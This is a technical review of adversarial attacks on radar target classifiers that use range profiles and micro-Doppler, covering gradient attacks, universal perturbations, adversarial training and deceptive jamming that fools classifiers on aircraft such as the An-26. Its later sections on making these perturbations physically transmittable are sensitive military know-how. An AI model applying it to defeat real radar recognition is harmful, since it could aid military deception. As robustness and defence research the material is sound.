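# Adversarial perturbations against radar range-profile and micro-Doppler target classifiers

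## How radars classify targets without images, and how a classifier is misled

Radar automatic target recognition identifies an object from the radio energy it reflects. A radar transmits a pulse and records the echo. The echo's delay gives the object's distance, and its shift in frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the antenna. Detection and tracking need little more than that, but recognition needs something in the echo that differs between an airliner and a business jet, a drone and a bird, or a person sitting down and a person falling. Some radars form a two-dimensional image to find these differences. A synthetic aperture radar, for instance, builds one by combining echoes gathered along a flight path. Others classify targets without an image, using either a range profile, which is the strength of the target's echo in successive slices of distance along the line of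 sight, or micro-Doppler, which is the frequency shifts that rotors, wheels or limbs add to an echo.

Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly classified both kinds of data with neural networks, which have a known weakness. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues found that carefully designed changes to a photograph, too small for a person to notice, could make a network misclassify it (recounted in Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*). A change computed to cause a wrong answer is called an adversarial perturbation. How much such changes matter for a radar depends on how its data are produced, since an adversary rarely has access to the numbers inside someone else's receiver.

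Radars classify targets without images mostly for speed. According to *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), recognition from range profiles avoids the long coherent integration (the gathering of many echoes with their phases intact) that an image requires, and so suits radars that must decide quickly. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, 2026) gives a related reason for long-range surveillance radars, which scan large areas quickly. Full two-dimensional maps take too much computation, so these radars commonly compress each target into a single line of numbers. This compression loses information, and two different objects can produce similar profiles from some directions because different arrangements of reflectors can be compressed to the same line.

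### The range profile

A range profile consists of range cells, each covering one slice of distance. The width of a cell depends on the bandwidth of the radar, meaning the span of frequencies in its pulse. Bi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to see in radar*, write it as

ΔR = c / (2B)

where c is the speed of light, 3×10⁸ metres per second, and B the bandwidth. The factor of two is there because the pulse travels out and back. A bandwidth of 400 MHz gives 3×10⁸ / (8×10⁸) = 0.375 m, so an aircraft 30 m long, pointing straight at the radar, fills 80 cells. With 1 GHz the cells shrink to 0.15 m and the same aircraft fills 200.

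The 400 MHz figure comes from a real radar whose recordings of three aircraft are often used in this literature: the Yak-42 (a jet airliner, 36.38 m long), the An-26 (a propeller transport, 23.80 m) and the Cessna Citation (a small jet, 14.40 m). They would fill about 97, 63 and 38 cells nose-on, and length alone would nearly be enough to tell them apart if they always faced the radar. But at 45 degrees off its axis, the Yak-42's fuselage covers only about 26 m of range, which is between the An-26's length and wingspan (29.20 m). A classifier therefore has to use the pattern of peaks inside the profile as well as its extent.

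Within a single cell the radar cannot separate anything. A cell may hold several scattering centres, which are parts of the target that return strong echoes, such as an engine inlet or a corner, and their echoes add as waves. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Temporal Deep Generative Model for Radar HRRP Target Recognition*, derive the value in a cell as, in slightly simplified notation,

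x = | Σᵢ σᵢ · exp(jφᵢ) |,  with φᵢ = θᵢ − 4πΔrᵢ/λ

Here σᵢ is the strength of the i-th scattering centre, θᵢ its initial phase, Δrᵢ its displacement along the line of sight as the target rotates, λ the wavelength and j the imaginary unit. The vertical bars mean that the profile keeps only the magnitude of the sum, not its phase. Two equal reflectors in one cell can produce any amplitude from zero to twice that of a single reflector.

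Very small movements determine whether echoes within a range cell reinforce or cancel each other. The radar in the aircraft recordings works at 5.52 GHz, a wavelength of 5.4 cm. Because the wave travels to the target and back, moving one reflecting point a quarter of a wavelength (about 1.4 cm) relative to another turns full reinforcement into full cancellation. Each cell is 37.5 cm wide, so its value depends on geometry far finer than the radar can resolve.

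*Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition* (López-Rodríguez, Escot-Bocanegra and colleagues, 2014) describes three sensitivities of aircraft range profiles. The first is to aspect angle, the direction from which the radar views the target. A slight turn changes how the echoes within a range cell interfere, so peaks rise and fall from one profile to the next (speckle). A wider turn moves scattering centres from one cell to another. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026), which draws on more than 900,000 radar signals from 753 vessels, reports that the same ship can also produce different profiles at close aspect angles. How quickly a profile changes with angle also limits how long an alteration to the target can keep misleading a classifier.

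The other two sensitivities are simpler. When the target's distance changes, the whole pattern shifts along the range cells. The overall height of the profile depends on transmitted power, distance, antenna gain and system losses, none of which depends on the type of target. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) apply the usual remedies in *A Deep Learning-Based Satellite Target Recognition Method Using Radar Data*, aligning the profiles by correlating them with each other and scaling every profile to the same energy.

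Because scaling fixes a profile's total energy, an attacker who adds a strong echo in one cell also lowers the value in every other cell. An added pulse with as much energy as the original profile would reduce the other values to about 71 per cent of what they were.

The effect of viewing angle is harder to remove. Lu and colleagues write the power in a cell as a steady part, which is the sum of the squared strengths of the scattering centres, plus a cross-term that varies with the phase differences between pairs of centres. They average the power over neighbouring angles to weaken the cross-term, and divide the viewing angles into sectors so that they compare only similar profiles. Brient and colleagues gave the classifier the aspect angle as an extra input, which raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average across three datasets. On one set of 100 ships, the accuracy of a residual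 network (a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections) rose from 64.3 to 73.6 per cent. They warn that some ships in that set appeared only at certain angles, so a network could have used the angle itself to identify them.

### Micro-Doppler

The phase in the formula above also explains the second kind of data. An echo from distance R has a phase of 4πR/λ, so a reflector approaching at speed v changes that phase by 4πv/λ radians every second, which is a frequency shift of

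f = 2v/λ

A person walking at 1.5 m/s towards a 10 GHz radar, which has a wavelength of 3 cm, shifts the echo by 100 Hz. The torso gives roughly that steady shift, while the arms and legs swing to higher and lower speeds around it. A drone's rotor produces a wider spread of shifts. *Securing Your Airspace* gives an example from Gannon and colleagues in which a propeller turns 30 times a second, and doubling the blades from 17 to 34 cm doubles the Doppler response. If 17 cm is the distance from hub to tip, the tip moves at 32 m/s, and the same 10 GHz radar would record shifts of up to about 2,100 Hz either side of the body's own, or about 4,300 Hz with the longer blade.

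The short-time Fourier transform shows when each of these frequencies occurs, which a single Fourier transform of the whole recording would not. It computes the frequencies present in a short window of the signal, moves the window along a little and repeats. The results, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, a map of echo strength against time and Doppler frequency. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, used a window of 64 samples with an overlap of 48, so each step moved the window 16 samples forward, and then resized the result to 128 by 128 values.

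Radar designers choose the window length to suit the motion they care about, because a longer window separates speeds more finely but blurs their timing. If a radar delivers 1,000 samples a second, a 64-sample window lasts 64 milliseconds and separates frequencies about 16 Hz apart, which at a 3 cm wavelength means speeds about 0.23 m/s apart. Doubling the window halves that spacing and doubles the blur in time. Even the 64-sample window covers nearly two turns of a rotor spinning 30 times a second, so the flashes from its separate blades run together.

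To make a cadence-velocity diagram, one takes the Fourier transform of each row of the spectrogram (one Doppler frequency) along time and keeps only the magnitude. The diagram shows how often each velocity recurs, so a walker's arm speeds appear at the rate of the arm swing. Moving the whole recording slightly earlier or later shifts the spectrogram sideways but leaves the diagram almost the same, because the move alters only the phases of this second transform. Without the phases, the diagram also no longer records the order in which the movements happened.

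### Which targets, and which networks

Much of the published work on range profiles concerns aircraft. In 2020, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers on 7,800 profiles of the Yak-42, the Cessna Citation and the An-26, and tested them on 5,200 others recorded at different elevation angles. Matching each profile against stored ones by correlation gave an accuracy of 59.0 per cent. A linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries, reached 87.1 per cent. A three-layer recurrent network reached 91.6 per cent, a one-dimensional convolutional network reached 92.6 per cent, and their own probabilistic recurrent model reached 93.5 per cent.

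The convolutional network slides small filters along the range cells. The recurrent network treats the profile as a sequence, here 16 overlapping stretches of 30 cells each. Lu and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit, a variant that retains information over longer sequences, on profiles of satellites. More recently, Brient and colleagues compared residual, plain convolutional and fully connected networks on single profiles of ships and of ten classes of military vehicle. The vehicle profiles were computed from radar images. For sequences of ship profiles, they added recurrent networks and a Transformer.

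Researchers have also tried large language models, but these have not displaced trained classifiers. Bi and colleagues converted the strongest peaks of each profile into text and gave a language model labelled examples. With twenty examples per class of the measured aircraft, GPT-4.1 classified 56.7 per cent of the profiles correctly, while a support vector machine trained on the same examples classified 84.4 per cent correctly.

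Micro-Doppler is useful for classifying targets whose parts move in characteristic ways. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) lists human activities, hand gestures, gait and drones among its uses. Because a spectrogram has the form of an image, most researchers classify it with two-dimensional convolutional networks like those used for photographs. The survey reports 98 per cent accuracy for one such network on hand gestures, and 94.2 per cent for a convolutional autoencoder (a network first trained to compress and rebuild its input) on twelve indoor activities. Others have used a 50-layer residual network to identify who is walking, and recurrent networks to classify activities that follow one another without a break. According to *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the spectrograms of cars, bicycles and pedestrians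 differ enough to distinguish them. A drone's spectrogram varies with the number of rotors and the length of the blades, as *Radar-Spectrogram-Based UAV Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* illustrates for several types of aircraft.

### Computing a perturbation

Training a classifier f means adjusting its parameters θ until a loss L, which measures how wrong its answers are, becomes small on the labelled examples. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the input instead. Given an input x with the true label y, the attacker looks for a change η that makes the loss as large as possible:

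maximise L(f(x + η), y), subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the profile of an airliner with that of a small jet. Gao and colleagues instead define the problem as finding the smallest η that changes the classifier's output.

The result depends on how one measures the size of η. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L₂ norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the L₀ norm is the number of values changed. For a range profile, limiting these norms roughly limits the change in each cell, the total energy of the perturbation, and the number of cells changed, respectively.

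A small limit on the change to each cell can still allow a large change to the whole profile. In a profile of 256 cells scaled to a total energy of 1, a typical cell has a value near 0.06. If every cell may change by 0.01, the perturbation can have up to 2.6 per cent as much energy as the profile. If the limit is 0.05, it can have up to 64 per cent. Limits from experiments that scale their data differently cannot be compared until they are converted to a common scale.

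The quickest way to fill a budget is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each cell raises the loss. FGSM moves every cell by the full ε in that direction, in a single step. If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the best perturbation under an L∞ limit of ε, and the loss would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Tiny changes suffice because the input has hundreds or thousands of values, and the change to each one raises the loss a little.

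Real networks are not straight-line functions, so the gradient soon goes out of date. The basic iterative method, BIM, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y)) ), starting from x⁰ = x

The operator Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same iteration but usually starts from a random point inside the budget. It is often repeated from several such points so that one poor start does not ruin the search. Czerkawski and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD, allowing each spectrogram value to change by at most 0.1. PGD is nearly always at least as strong as FGSM at the same budget, so withstanding FGSM alone is weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

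The Carlini-Wagner attack drops the fixed budget and searches for a perturbation that is as small as possible while still working. In its L₂ form, aimed at a chosen wrong class t, it solves

minimise ‖η‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + η) − Zₜ(x + η), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i. The second term shrinks as the score of class t overtakes all the others, and κ sets the margin by which it must win. The constant c balances size against success, and the attacker finds a good value by trying several. The method is slow, because each input needs its own lengthy search. Its results also read differently from those of PGD. For PGD one reports the accuracy left at a given budget, and for Carlini-Wagner the average size of change that was needed.

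All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is one fixed change v, within the budget, that makes the classifier err on most inputs. The attacker builds it by passing repeatedly through a collection of examples, adding a small change to v for each example it does not yet mislead and bringing v back within the budget. A universal perturbation is usually weaker than a tailored one of the same size, but it is useful against radar because a target does not know its next profile in advance, and v needs no calculation at the time of the attack. It must still work under the changes of aspect and shifts along range described above.

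### What the attacker knows and wants

In their basic forms, FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner all require the gradient, which is computed from the classifier's parameters. This is the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks the parameters and commonly trains a substitute classifier, computes perturbations on it, and relies on transfer, meaning that the same perturbations also fool the classifier under attack. Gao and colleagues add a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's type and structure but not its weights. They note that white-box perturbations tend to succeed often on the network they were computed on but transfer poorly, and that methods for improving transfer lower the success rate on the original network somewhat.

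Gao and colleagues' definition of a black-box attacker still allows queries, meaning the attacker can submit inputs and observe the classifier's outputs. Someone with a copy of a commercial gesture sensor can do this, but an aircraft observed by a foreign radar cannot, because the radar's operators do not reveal the classifier's output. Gao and colleagues also make this point, and they note that most radar work up to 2023 nevertheless assumed a white-box attacker. Results from that work are best read as worst-case estimates.

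An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In a targeted version of FGSM or PGD, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising it for the true one. The number of classes affects how much either kind of success means. With three aircraft, an untargeted attack has only two possible wrong answers. With the 100 ships of Brient and colleagues, which have only 24 distinct lengths, an untargeted attack might only confuse two nearly identical vessels, which would be less serious than classifying a merchant ship as a warship.

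### Adversarial training

The most common defence puts the attack inside the training. In place of the ordinary loss, the designer minimises the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + η), y) ]

Each round of adversarial training runs PGD against the current network on a batch of examples, then updates the parameters on the perturbed examples, often mixed with clean ones. A 20-step attack needs 20 gradient calculations before each update, so training takes about 21 times as much computation as standard training.

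Researchers disagree about why adversarial training helps. Gao and colleagues report one view that the perturbed examples simply enlarge the training set, and another that the network learns to rely on features spread across the whole input rather than on local detail. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean data. A variant called TRADES splits the error into ordinary error and error from examples near a class boundary, and lets the designer weight the two.

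Adversarial training protects against perturbations of the kind and size used in training, and may not protect against others. An attacker can also compute new perturbations against the hardened network, so testing only on perturbations computed for the original network overstates the defence's robustness. Designers can also restrict which perturbations the inner maximisation searches over. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme for radar images in which the training perturbations take the form of scattering centres on the target, and it resisted attacks of that form.

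### Digital, signal-level and physical attacks

A radar classifier receives its input after several steps. The target reflects the radar signal, the echo travels to the receiver, the receiver records it, processing turns it into a profile or a spectrogram, and alignment and scaling prepare it for the network. An attack can enter at three points. A digital attack, the kind assumed so far, changes the stored data after these steps. A signal-level attack changes the radio signal, for example by transmitting something that arrives along with the echo. A physical attack changes the target itself, through its shape, its reflectors or the way its parts move.

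With photographs, the gap between altering stored data and altering the physical signal is fairly narrow, since an attacker can print a pattern and let a camera record it. For radar, as Gao and colleagues point out, the perturbation has to appear as coherent energy in the echo. Suppose an attacker wants to reduce a range cell's value from 0.10 to 0.05. In the stored data they can subtract 0.05, but in the radio signal they can only add a second wave. Adding one of strength 0.05 gives anything from 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the phase at which it arrives. At 5.52 GHz, a distance error of 0.7 cm shifts that phase by a quarter of a cycle. Adding energy to an empty cell is far easier, because there is no echo to interfere with, but the sign pattern that FGSM produces usually requires decreases in many cells as well as increases.

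A digital attack on a 128 by 128 spectrogram edits its 16,384 values independently. Neighbouring columns are computed from overlapping stretches of one signal, though, so the edited spectrogram may not match any signal a target could return.

A successful digital attack therefore shows that the classifier's decision boundaries lie close to its data, which is useful to know and easy to test. It does not show that anybody outside the radar could exploit the weakness. A failed digital attack is also limited evidence of robustness. A classifier that withstood every change within a budget would also withstand any signal-level or physical change whose effect on the input stayed within that budget, but jammers have no reason to stay within it. Ordinary jamming, of the sort *JointHRRP-Net* deals with, uses unconcealed energy to make the target's peaks hard to distinguish.

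Signal-level experiments are more realistic the more they account for the receiver's processing, uncertain timing and phase, and the scaling of the profile. Physical experiments are more realistic still if they use a real target. Many researchers instead calculate the altered echo with electromagnetic software, but simulated profiles are cleaner than measured ones. López-Rodríguez and colleagues compared simulated airliners with recordings of the same types in flight and found noticeable differences, partly because their models treated every aircraft as a perfect conductor with no protruding parts. A perturbation that works on simulated echoes may therefore not work on measured ones.

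## First attacks on aircraft range profiles, 2019 and 2020

The first attack on a range-profile classifier was digital, white-box and untargeted. In 2019 Yijun Yuan, Jinwei Wan and Bo Chen adapted FGSM, the one-step gradient method, to attack a convolutional network that classified the measured recordings of the Yak-42, the Cessna Citation and the An-26. Gao and colleagues, who reviewed the field in 2023, credit them with being the first to apply the classic attacks on photograph classifiers to range profiles.

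Yuan, Wan and Chen called their method the Robust HRRP Attack. "Robust" describes the attack here, though elsewhere in this literature it usually describes a classifier. Plain FGSM assumes that the perturbation lands in exactly the cells the attacker computed it for, at exactly the computed strength. Their modified version still works when the position or strength is somewhat wrong.

### Tolerating errors of position and size

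A small error of position can undo FGSM almost completely. Suppose the loss is nearly linear around a profile, and write gᵢ for its gradient in range cell i. FGSM then raises the loss by ε Σ|gᵢ|. If the whole perturbation lands one cell to the side, each cell receives the sign meant for its neighbour, and the rise becomes

ε Σᵢ sign(gᵢ₋₁) · gᵢ

When neighbouring gradients have unrelated signs, the terms of this sum mostly cancel, and the tailored perturbation does little more than random noise would. The filters of a convolutional network span several cells, so neighbouring gradients usually agree to some extent and the attack weakens less abruptly. Still, one cell of the aircraft radar is only 0.375 m wide, which corresponds to an echo delay of 2.5 nanoseconds.

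Gao and colleagues describe the modification by its purpose and give no formula. The standard way to get this kind of tolerance is to average the gradient over the errors one expects. For shifts of up to k cells either way, the perturbation in cell i becomes

ηᵢ = ε · sign( gᵢ₋ₖ + … + gᵢ + … + gᵢ₊ₖ )

Averaging weakens the attack. If the gradients in different cells are independent, the averaged perturbation raises the loss at each of the 2k + 1 positions by about 1/√(2k + 1) as much as FGSM does at the one correct position. The effect falls to 58 per cent if the attack tolerates an error of one cell, and to a third if it tolerates four cells (1.5 m). An attacker would need a larger perturbation budget to make up the difference.

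Errors in the perturbation's amplitude do less harm. If the network is approximated as linear, a perturbation that arrives 20 per cent too weak loses 20 per cent of its effect. Real networks are nonlinear, so a perturbation that arrives too strong can overshoot the region where the gradient was a good guide. Averaging over several amplitudes deals with this in the same way. Amplitude errors are hard to avoid in a radio signal, because the amplitude of a target's echo falls with the square of its distance from the radar, while the amplitude of a signal sent from the target at constant power falls only in proportion to the distance. A perturbation set correctly at 50 km would therefore be twice as strong, relative to the echo, at 100 km.

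### An An-26 classified as a Yak-42

In the example that Gao and colleagues show, the attack changes every range cell of a clean An-26 profile, and the network then classifies the profile as a Yak-42. The Yak-42 is one and a half times as long as the An-26, a difference of about 34 cells when both aircraft point at the radar. So either the network gave little weight to the target's length, or it treated the changed empty cells on either side as part of the aircraft.

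The second explanation deserves some weight, because most of the profile is empty. The example covers roughly 250 cells, or 94 m, and an An-26 seen nose-on fills 63 of them, so about three quarters of the perturbation lies where there is no aircraft. The FGSM perturbation is also negative in about half of those empty cells, where the magnitude is already close to zero. An attacker editing a stored array can write the resulting negative values or clip them to zero, but a radar echo cannot have a negative magnitude.

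One altered profile is enough to show that the attack can work, but judging how well it works requires the fall in accuracy over a whole test set at a stated budget, and Gao and colleagues give neither the accuracy nor the budget. Guo and colleagues found in 2020 that convolutional networks classify about 93 per cent of the clean profiles in these recordings correctly, while guessing among the three aircraft gives 33 per cent. A white-box attack can push accuracy well below 33 per cent because it steers each profile away from the right answer. An accuracy of 30 per cent after an attack would make the network useless, even though the attack had failed on almost a third of the profiles.

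Wan took the work further in his doctoral thesis at Xidian University in 2020, again with the three aircraft. He used optimisation to find universal perturbations, both targeted and untargeted. In its simplest form the optimisation looks for one change v that solves

maximise over ‖v‖ ≤ ε the average of L(f(x + v), y)

where the average runs over a collection of profiles x with their true labels y. Universal perturbations suit moving aircraft because a tailored one goes out of date so quickly. With two reflectors at the same range but 10 m apart across the line of sight, a turn of about 0.08 degrees is enough to change their echoes from full reinforcement to full cancellation.

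### The data behind the 2020 study

The other early study, *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), almost certainly used ground vehicles as targets, though it often appears alongside the aircraft work. Its abstract mentions only "actual radar data", but Gao and colleagues' review lists the data as range profiles restored from MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar images of military vehicles.

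The two descriptions are compatible because a radar measured the vehicles and a computer later derived the range profiles from the radar images. For the source of the data, the review cites *A Novel Multi-Input Bidirectional LSTM and HMM Based Approach for Target Recognition* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2019), which includes a procedure for turning real radar images into range profiles. Teng Huang, the first author of the 2020 attack paper, was joint first author and corresponding author of the 2019 paper. Deriving vehicle profiles from images was an accepted method. *HRRP feature extraction and recognition method of radar ground target* (2019), for example, also tested its convolutional network on the MSTAR data.

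A radar image can be converted into a set of range profiles because it is built by combining many profiles taken at slightly different angles, and that step can be reversed.

First, researchers often average neighbouring profiles before classifying them. Gao, Huang and colleagues divide consecutive profiles into groups and average each group. In their illustration, one profile covers 0.01 degrees of viewing angle, so an average of ten covers 0.1 degrees. They cite an earlier study in which averaging raised the share of correct identifications from 37 to 97 per cent. Averaging ten profiles cuts independent noise to about 32 per cent of its amplitude, but it leaves a universal perturbation at full strength because the perturbation is the same in every profile. If Huang and colleagues prepared their profiles in the same way, a comparison between noise and the perturbation would depend on whether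 they added them before or after averaging.

A 7 m tank fills only about 19 range cells of 0.375 m, and the surrounding ground also returns an echo. Gao and colleagues report that, on MSTAR images, ordinary networks rely heavily on the background, while adversarially trained networks rely mainly on the target. If the same is true of range profiles computed from those images, any successful attack may partly exploit background patterns specific to MSTAR.

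### Four algorithms

Huang and colleagues built two attacks for individual profiles, whose perturbations they call "fine-grained", and two universal attacks. Each pair has one untargeted attack and one that targets a chosen class.

The untargeted attack on a single profile uses a binary search to find how large a change in a given direction must be to make the classifier wrong. The search starts with one size that leaves the classification correct and a larger one that makes it wrong. It tests the size halfway between and keeps the half of the interval where the classification switches. Ten tests narrow the interval by a factor of 1,024, so a search that began between 0 and 0.08 would find the necessary change to within 0.0001. The search assumes that a successful perturbation still works when enlarged, which may not hold if the decision boundary is curved. As with the Carlini-Wagner attack,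 the natural way to report the results is as an average perturbation size.

Huang and colleagues used many iterations for the targeted attack on a single profile. Moving a profile into a chosen class is harder than moving it out of its true class, because the nearest boundary may lead to a different class. Repeated small steps let the attack correct its direction. PatSnap's patent database entry *HRRP targeted adversarial sample generation method based on deep learning* also describes iteration for the single profile and scaling for the general perturbation, and claims computational efficiency.

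The untargeted universal perturbation is made by aggregating several fine-grained ones. This works if the individual perturbations have something in common; otherwise, averaging only shrinks them. For example, if 20 per cent of each perturbation's energy lies in a common direction and the rest is unrelated from one profile to the next, averaging 25 of them keeps the common part intact and reduces the energy of the rest from 80 per cent to about 3 per cent. The common direction then holds 86 per cent of the remaining energy, and the attacker can scale up the result to fill the budget.

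Huang and colleagues made the targeted universal perturbation by scaling up a single fine-grained one. The reasoning is that a change which moves one tank's profile towards another class probably moves other profiles the same way, though not always far enough, so a larger multiple will push more of them into that class. The energy grows with the square of the multiple, so tripling a perturbation that has 2.6 per cent of the profile's energy brings it to 23 per cent. At some multiple the perturbation is no longer subtle and amounts to adding a second target to the profile. Success rates for this fourth algorithm would therefore mean little without the size of the perturbation.

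### Comparison with noise, and transfer

Huang and colleagues report that their perturbations harm the classifier more than random noise does. A comparison like this is necessary because every radar receiver adds noise, and a classifier that fails under any disturbance has a weakness that isn't specific to adversarial perturbations. In a linear approximation of the loss, if the perturbation's signs are random instead of matching the gradient's, the contributions of the cells partly cancel, and the loss is as likely to fall as to rise. If the gradients follow a normal distribution, the tailored perturbation changes the loss by about 0.8√N times as much as typical random noise, where N is the number of values in the input.

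The factor is about 13 for 256 range cells and about 100 for a 128 by 128 image, which has 16,384 values. By this estimate, an attacker has considerably less leverage over a range profile than over an image, so budgets that suffice against images of vehicles may be too small against their profiles. The estimate also makes random noise a weak baseline, since any perturbation that uses the gradient sensibly should outperform it. An ordinary jamming pulse of equal energy would have been a more demanding comparison. The abstract describes the perturbed profiles only as having "certain aggressiveness" and gives no success rate or budget.

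Huang and colleagues also found that the universal perturbation had "transferability and generalization ability". Generalisation usually means that a perturbation works on profiles that were not used to compute it. According to Gao and colleagues' table, the study used a convolutional network and a fully connected one. Success across these two networks is better evidence that the attack carries over than success between two convolutional networks would be, because convolutional and fully connected networks process a profile quite differently.

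Transferring a perturbation between two networks trained on the same collection is still an easy case, because the classifier in a foreign radar would have been trained on other recordings. The nearest measurement of that harder case comes from images. In 2022, *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* computed universal perturbations without access to the classifier or its training data. On MSTAR and a set of simulated images, with a limit of 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a single perturbation fooled eight networks on 64.6 per cent of images on average. Images give an attacker more leverage than range profiles, so the same approach may well do worse on profiles.

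Gao and colleagues say that designing perturbations that work at different radar resolutions is an open problem. An FGSM perturbation often raises one range cell and lowers the next. A radar with half the bandwidth would merge those two cells, and the changes would largely cancel before they reached a classifier.

### Vehicles, aircraft and ships

Few attacks on range profiles have been published, and they cover few targets. Gao and colleagues found four studies up to 2023, three of which used the Yak-42, the Cessna and the An-26. Huang and colleagues' study is the only one on ground vehicles. Since then, Shen, Chen and Zhong have attacked a small convolutional network with FGSM, PGD and transferred perturbations and proposed a defence, again for three types of air target (*Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*). *A Contrastive-Based Adversarial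 Training Algorithm for HRRP Target Recognition* (2023) is also about defence.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on the range profiles of ships, although data exist: *MFN Decomposition* used recordings of 753 vessels. An attack could have a larger or smaller effect on ships than on aircraft. A ship 200 m long fills more than 500 cells of 0.375 m, which by the estimate above gives an attacker more leverage. However, ship classifiers are less accurate to begin with. The residual network that Brient and colleagues tested on 100 ships misclassified about a third of clean profiles when it did not know the aspect angle, and an attack on such a network would have to be measured against that error rate.

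### Changing every cell in a file and on the air

All the attacks in this section, including Wan's, change every range cell. Gao and colleagues note that this is easy to do in a stored profile, because the attacker only has to adapt a method designed for photographs to one-dimensional input and needs little computation. They add that the resulting perturbations are hard to reproduce in the radio signal.

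An attacker on board an An-26 who tried to transmit an FGSM pattern would have to control the signal separately in each of 256 cells of 2.5 nanoseconds, over 0.64 microseconds in total and across the radar's full 400 MHz bandwidth. The attacker would also need to know the profile the radar was about to record, because the gradient depends on it. In the 63 cells that the aircraft fills, the attacker probably would not know the phase of the echo, and so could not control whether the signal raised or lowered each cell's value. In the 193 empty cells, the transmitter can only add energy, which matches the FGSM pattern in about half of them. On this estimate, about 96 of the 256 cells, or 38 per cent, would change as intended.

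The receiver also limits what can reach the profile. Everything that arrives goes through pulse compression, the filtering that squeezes a long transmitted pulse into narrow peaks. *JointHRRP-Net* describes the profile after this step as the sum of the target's echo, any jamming and the noise. Real jamming therefore has a characteristic form. In *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) study what they regard as the mainstream countermeasure, in which a jammer samples parts of the radar's own pulse and sends them back. They describe the resulting distortion with a point spread function, the shape that a single reflecting point takes in the profile, and train their network to find features that stay the same as the jamming parameters change. The distortion can be severe, but a few parameters determine it, whereas FGSM chooses a sign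 for each of 256 cells.

Gao and colleagues point out that range profiles, unlike radar images, need no compensation for the target's motion and no correction for echoes that drift between range cells, so a transmitted perturbation has fewer processing steps to survive. Classifiers may also be poorly prepared for such perturbations. In 2026, *JointHRRP-Net* found that most recognition methods for range profiles still assumed an input with only the target in it, or one with mild corruption. The attack is more manageable if it alters only part of the profile, and by 2022 researchers had combined a search for the most vulnerable cells with a deceptive jammer that altered only those.

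## Deceptive jamming of selected range cells

Chuan Du, Yulai Cong, Lei Zhang and colleagues combined the search and the jammer in *A practical deceptive jamming method based on vulnerable location awareness adversarial attack* (2022). Calling the method "practical" implies a criticism of the earlier attacks, which changed every range cell, because such perturbations are hard to reproduce in a radio signal. Another drawback for a jammer, according to Gao and colleagues, is that the background in the cells around a moving target changes quickly, so a pattern fitted to it soon stops matching.

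Du and colleagues therefore changed only a few range cells of the profile. They first looked for the cells where a change does most to mislead the classifier, and then had a jammer add a pulse of a set amplitude in each.

Deceptive jamming is much older than adversarial perturbation. A Chinese textbook chapter, *雷达干扰原理* ("Principles of radar jamming"), divides jamming into two kinds. Suppression jamming hides the echo in noise so that the radar cannot detect the target. Deceptive jamming feeds the radar false targets or false information, so that it misses the real target or measures its position or speed wrongly. Both kinds act on detection and tracking. Du and colleagues also used a signal that the radar takes for an echo, as in deceptive jamming, but aimed it at the classifier, so the radar could track the aircraft correctly and still misidentify it.

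### Searching for the vulnerable cells

There are about 8.8 billion ways to pick five range cells out of 256, and about 7 million ways to pick five of the 63 cells that an An-26 fills when seen nose-on. Du and colleagues searched with differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses by recombining them.

In the usual form of this method, the attacker starts with a few hundred random candidates, each a short list of cells with a pulse amplitude for every cell. The attacker makes a new candidate by adding a fraction of the difference between two candidates to a third. If the third candidate's first pulse lies in cell 40, the other two have theirs in cells 52 and 46, and the fraction is one half, the new candidate's first pulse goes in cell 40 + 0.5 × (52 − 46) = 43. The attacker then adds the new candidate's pulses to the profile and runs the classifier. The new candidate replaces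 an old one only if it lowers the true class's score further. The differences between candidates are large at first and shrink as the population settles, so the search automatically moves from coarse to fine steps.

With 400 candidates and 100 rounds, the search runs the classifier 40,000 times, far fewer than 8.8 billion, but it is not guaranteed to find the best five cells. It needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradient, so a black-box attacker who can query the classifier can use it.

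Changing only a few cells takes more energy than changing all of them to raise the loss by the same amount. If the loss is nearly linear in the input and its gradients across 256 cells follow a normal distribution, the five largest gradients make up only about 6.5 per cent of the total. To raise the loss as much as FGSM does, the pulses in those five cells must each be about 15 times as large as the FGSM step, and together they carry between four and five times as much energy as the FGSM perturbation. For an FGSM step of 0.01 on a profile scaled to an energy of 1, each pulse is about 0.15, slightly more than the value of a typical cell on the An-26 (about 0.13).

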